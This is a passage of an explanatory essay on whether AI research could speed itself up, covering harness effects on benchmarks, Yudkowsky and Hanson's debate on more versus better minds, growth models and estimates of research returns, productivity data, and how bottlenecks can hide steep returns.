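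Other models seem to have been held back in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of similar changes on Sol. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent, compared with 30.16 per cent on the official test. Both companies are reporting on their own products, and Strands Agents' result needs an independent check. ARC Prize deliberately kept the standard harness simple so that models from different companies would face the same conditions.

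### What applies to brains

The arithmetic of long tasks applies to anyone who has to get many steps right. Some stone tools made after about 600,000 years ago took eighteen steps, while earlier ones had taken at most seven. A toolmaker who succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time finishes a seven-step tool in 48 per cent of attempts, but an eighteen-step tool in only 15 per cent. If the success rate per step rises to 96 per cent, the toolmaker finishes the eighteen-step tool in 48 per cent of attempts too. A modest gain in care or memory could therefore have made a new range of tools achievable. Toolmakers can often repair a bad strike, so they may have needed an even smaller gain.

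Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier failures. In METR's data, people completed tasks of an hour and a half about half the time. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 6 per cent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 per cent. Ord also points out that the figures combine people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if nobody corrected anything.

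The numbers in the scaling laws don't apply to brains. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, over ten thousand times fewer than the number of tokens Chinchilla learned from. According to Hoffmann's formula, a model trained on so little text would be very bad at language, however large it was, yet the child speaks fluently. Brains learn from experience far more efficiently than these models do, so nobody can use the formula to work out how much early humans gained from a brain four times as large.

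The closest human counterpart to a harness is probably pen and paper. Someone who can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their head can do it easily on paper, because the paper holds the intermediate results. Astra's two scores are a measured example of how differently two equally capable minds can perform when only one can keep its earlier work.

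## Whether more capable AI brings disproportionately more progress

A laboratory that halves the computing its AI model needs can use the saving to run twice as many copies or a better model. The better model is the right choice only if it achieves more than the extra copies would, which depends on the second link, from ability to results. So far, AI has increased the amount of code people write much more than the number of finished products or the pace of research. This is evidence against steep returns at present, but bottlenecks in the work could be hiding them.

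### More minds and better minds

Yudkowsky ranks the ways to add thinking power as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", meaning that more minds help least, larger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most.

His case for speed over numbers comes from computer science. One fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but ten slow processors can't always replace a fast one, because some steps need the result of an earlier step. Research often has such steps. For example, nobody could invent the transistor before people understood electricity. The argument shows that speed is at least as good as numbers, but not how much better it is. If the work divides into independent parts, such as testing a thousand candidate drugs, speed has no advantage over numbers.

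His case for size is a guess, and he admits to some hand-waving. He thinks researchers with brains four times as large would achieve more than a group of ordinary researchers four times as numerous. His case for design relies on the claim that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because the person also has centuries of human knowledge.

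In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, a rare direct contest between one strong mind and many weaker ones. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, although the team played far better than its best members could have alone. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and he accepts that this substantially weakens the evidence. Most of the voters were also much weaker players than Kasparov. Copies of an AI could all be as skilled as the best one, so they should combine better than the World Team did.

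Yudkowsky thinks science has gained little from adding people. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Discoveries may be getting harder, or they may have to be made one after another, and AI researchers would face both problems too. But the cause may be human institutions, for example if new ideas aren't accepted until an older generation retires. Yudkowsky favours this last explanation. If he is right, a large population of AIs could benefit much more from its numbers than human scientists have.

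In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate in 2011, Robin Hanson argues that powerful new designs for thinking in general are rare. He argues that most innovation consists of small improvements, and that intelligence covers so many tasks that a single insight is unlikely to improve them all. He adds that whatever first set humans apart made the population they could support grow faster, as farming and industry did later, but did not immediately increase it. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* also reports that citations to individual papers don't suggest large, isolated leaps in any academic field.

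The history of AI software supports each of them in part. Most of the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested brought small gains, as Hanson would expect, but the Transformer brought a very large one. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that an AI could still gain a large lead from small insights alone if it found ten or a hundred times as many each week as the best human researcher.

Hanson's formal model of an economy of copied human minds left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. When Yudkowsky took this to mean that Hanson thought such minds mattered little, Hanson replied that leaving an effect out of a model doesn't imply that it is negligible. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but still thought the omission made Hanson's forecasts too low.

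### A growth model for software

Economists use a simple model to study whether AI research will speed itself up. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much an AI does with a given amount of computing, and let E be research effort. The percentage growth rate of S is proportional to

E^L / S^B

where L is the return to research effort and B is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. If B is 1, the same effort brings half as much growth once the software is twice as good.

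Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(L − B), which increases over time if L is larger than B, or equivalently if r = L/B is above 1. The table shows the results when B is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| L | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
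|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the last row, the level would become infinite after 3.4 years, so in reality L must fall or B must rise before then.

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* discusses an equivalent equation, based on one in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In it, intelligence I grows by A I^α per unit of time, where A is a constant and α corresponds to 1 + L − B. If α is 0.5, as in the first row, I grows roughly as the square of time. Each year then adds more intelligence than the year before, but each doubling takes longer, so whether progress is speeding up depends on which of the two is measured.

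In this model, better software only allows more copies to run, so a value of r above 1 does not mean that returns to better minds are steep. The model can include better minds if we assume that doubling S multiplies effective research effort by 2^q. If q is 1, an improved researcher is worth no more than extra copies of the old one. If Yudkowsky's ranking is right, q is higher. Progress accelerates when q times r is above 1, so if r is 0.8, it accelerates for any q above 1.25. The steepness of returns near the human level affects the forecast through q, for which there is no agreed measurement.

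### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from any field that has improved at a steady percentage rate while research effort kept growing. The extra effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so r is the number of doublings in performance for each doubling of effort.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that keeping up the usual pace of chip improvement took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, or about four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so r for chips is about 5. For the productivity of the whole American economy, their figures imply an r of only about 0.3. Much of the difference comes from how progress is measured, since a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make the people who use it twice as productive.

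Estimates for software are closer to 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, chose a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If B is 1, each doubling would take one and a half times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and a sixth as long at the top. We therefore can't tell from the data whether AI research would accelerate.

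The answer also depends on what counts as research effort. Suppose a field's efficiency doubles every year while its number of researchers grows by 50 per cent a year. Then r is 1.7. But if progress also depends on computers for running experiments, and effort including those computers triples every year, r is 0.6. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI laboratories to test whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. One version of their analysis suggested that they can, but a version that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments suggested that they can't.

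Epoch's estimates for software measure how much less computing power a program needs to get the same result, so they include the benefit of running more AI systems but not of making each one more capable. Davidson and Houlden tried to account for more capable systems and for a fixed supply of chips, but had to rely heavily on judgement for both.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, measures AI research effort by the number of AI systems doing research, as a deliberately cautious baseline. The computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the number of AI systems doing research at a laboratory could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The paper says the baseline probably understates the growth in AI research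 effort, because laboratories could run fewer but smarter models. It notes that some human researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues, although their brains and schooling differ only modestly.

That comparison is weaker evidence for steep returns than it seems, because differences in people's achievements also come from luck and from rewards that depend on rank. The baseline may also be too high as a measure of effective effort, because the paper's figure is a count of workers and, as the Kasparov match showed, adding workers can bring much less than a proportionate gain. If L is 0.5, a population 25 times as large raises the rate of progress only fivefold.

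### The effect on finished work

Measurements of people using AI show large gains in activity and much smaller gains in output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. If the two figures describe the same programmers, 2.8 times as much activity brought 1.3 times as many releases. If each further 2.8-fold increase in activity had the same effect, tenfold activity would bring about 1.8 times as many releases.

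Downloads did not rise to match. They are an imperfect measure of value, since people have limited time to try new programs, and a program with few users may be very useful to them. But the pattern is what one would expect if writing code is only an early step. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

Laboratories' accounts of their own work suggest larger effects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff moving from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says its Claude models write 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before it previewed its coding agent, and that code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026. These figures are self-reported, and the quality of the code may not have risen with the quantity.

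In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. This is compatible with an eightfold rise in coding. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, doing it eight times as fast would cut the total time by 44 per cent and make research only 1.8 times as fast.

OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August (chart reproduced in Willison, 2026). Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures are also self-reported. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much more they discover with them.

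METR has tried to compare people and agents on the same research task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated the work involved by interviewing two of the most active contributors, and had an AI model estimate it separately. Both estimates came to about 16 hours of human work for each 1 per cent of speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500.

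METR then asked six AI models to improve an already highly optimized version of the program, with a budget of up to $10,000. At the estimated cost of human work, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of roughly 4 per cent, though METR warns that this cost estimate is very uncertain. According to The Decoder, the agents have contributed little so far. People had already made the easy improvements before the agents began, so the test avoids one common way of overstating what agents contribute.

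Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. They wrote the paper because several prominent researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, had said that agents can contribute to advanced research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit.

Automating a large share of the work can bring only a modest gain if that share was easy. Suppose a robot can pick the 80 per cent of apples that are easiest to reach, which took people only 40 per cent of their time. If people leave those apples to the robot, they finish in 60 per cent of the time, so the harvest is about 1.7 times as fast. Ten more robots of the same height would add almost nothing, but a slightly taller one could save a great deal of time, because the higher apples take so much longer to pick. If AI worked the same way, returns to greater capability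 would be steep even though running more copies added little and the overall gain so far looked small.

### Whether AI research already sustains itself

A modest gain in research speed can still matter if it feeds into the next model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and eight other economists represent AI progress as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Whether the loop accelerates depends on the product of its elasticities.

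In a simple loop with invented numbers, 1 per cent better AI raises research output by 0.6 per cent, and 1 per cent more research output makes AI 1.2 per cent better. Multiplying 0.6 by 1.2 gives 0.72, so a first improvement of 1 per cent leads to another of 0.72 per cent, then 0.52, and so on, adding up to about 3.6 per cent. If 1 per cent better AI instead raised research output by 0.9 per cent, the product would be 1.08 and each improvement would be larger than the last. This product has the same role as k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy.

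Cunningham and his colleagues roughly estimate that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad improvement, since AI systems might become very good at the benchmarks laboratories use for AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. A laboratory could then report rapid progress while most of the economy changed little.

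World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. Investment on that scale can improve AI quickly even if AI contributes nothing to its own research, so fast progress does not prove that there is self-sustaining feedback.

Slow progress doesn't prove that the feedback is weak, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a system can pass the point of self-amplification before anyone sees progress accelerate. If the product in the loop rises from 0.99 to 1.01, growth hardly changes in the following months. Hanson argues that innovations spread between rivals. In the model, organizations that share improvements can have self-amplifying research as a group even if no single organization's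 research is self-amplifying. Such feedback could speed up AI everywhere without giving any one laboratory a decisive lead.

### How bottlenecks hide steep returns

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, and its steps have to happen one after another. Suppose also that AI can do some of the steps a hundred or a thousand times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual speed.

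| Share of the work that AI can do | Overall speed with 100-fold AI | Overall speed with 1,000-fold AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 1,000 times |

While people still do a tenth of the work, making the AI ten times faster speeds up the project by only 8 per cent. An economist who studied such projects would conclude that better AI brings sharply diminishing returns. But once AI does all the work, the same improvement makes the project ten times faster. Broadening AI's skills also brings steep returns as it takes over the last of the work, because going from 99 to 100 per cent speeds up the project elevenfold if the AI is fast enough.

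A 30 per cent rise in releases is consistent with an AI that adds little, but also with one that is very good at coding and can't yet decide what to build. Researchers can't tell these apart from total output until the human steps are nearly gone, so they need to measure each step separately and record how long the remaining human steps take.

The table probably exaggerates how suddenly the gains would arrive. It assumes that a project always needs the same steps in the same proportions, but a team with almost free coding could run more simulations and fewer physical experiments. In a 2023 model of AI progress, Davidson used studies of other industries to choose a value for how well a plentiful input can replace a scarce one. With that value, if all tasks are equally important and people can move to the tasks that remain, unlimited AI on half the tasks would raise output up to eightfold,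 compared with a doubling under the table's fixed proportions. More of the benefit would then come before the last human step was automated, giving observers more warning.

Automating the last human step in research also leaves delays that people don't cause, such as waiting for telescopes, particle accelerators and AI training runs. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night so their staff can sleep, and that managers would keep the instruments running if these were the main limit. He infers that human thought is the bottleneck in most fields, so faster minds could speed up research a lot. He still thinks slow instruments could delay an AI that had quickly improved its thinking.

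His example of a way around slow instruments was predicting a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. In 2013 he argued that if this could be solved by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, and biologists now use it widely, but no such nanotechnology has followed. This only partly tests his claim, because he had in mind a superintelligence that could also design new proteins and plan what to do with them. AlphaFold also relied on more than thought, since it learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades in the lab.
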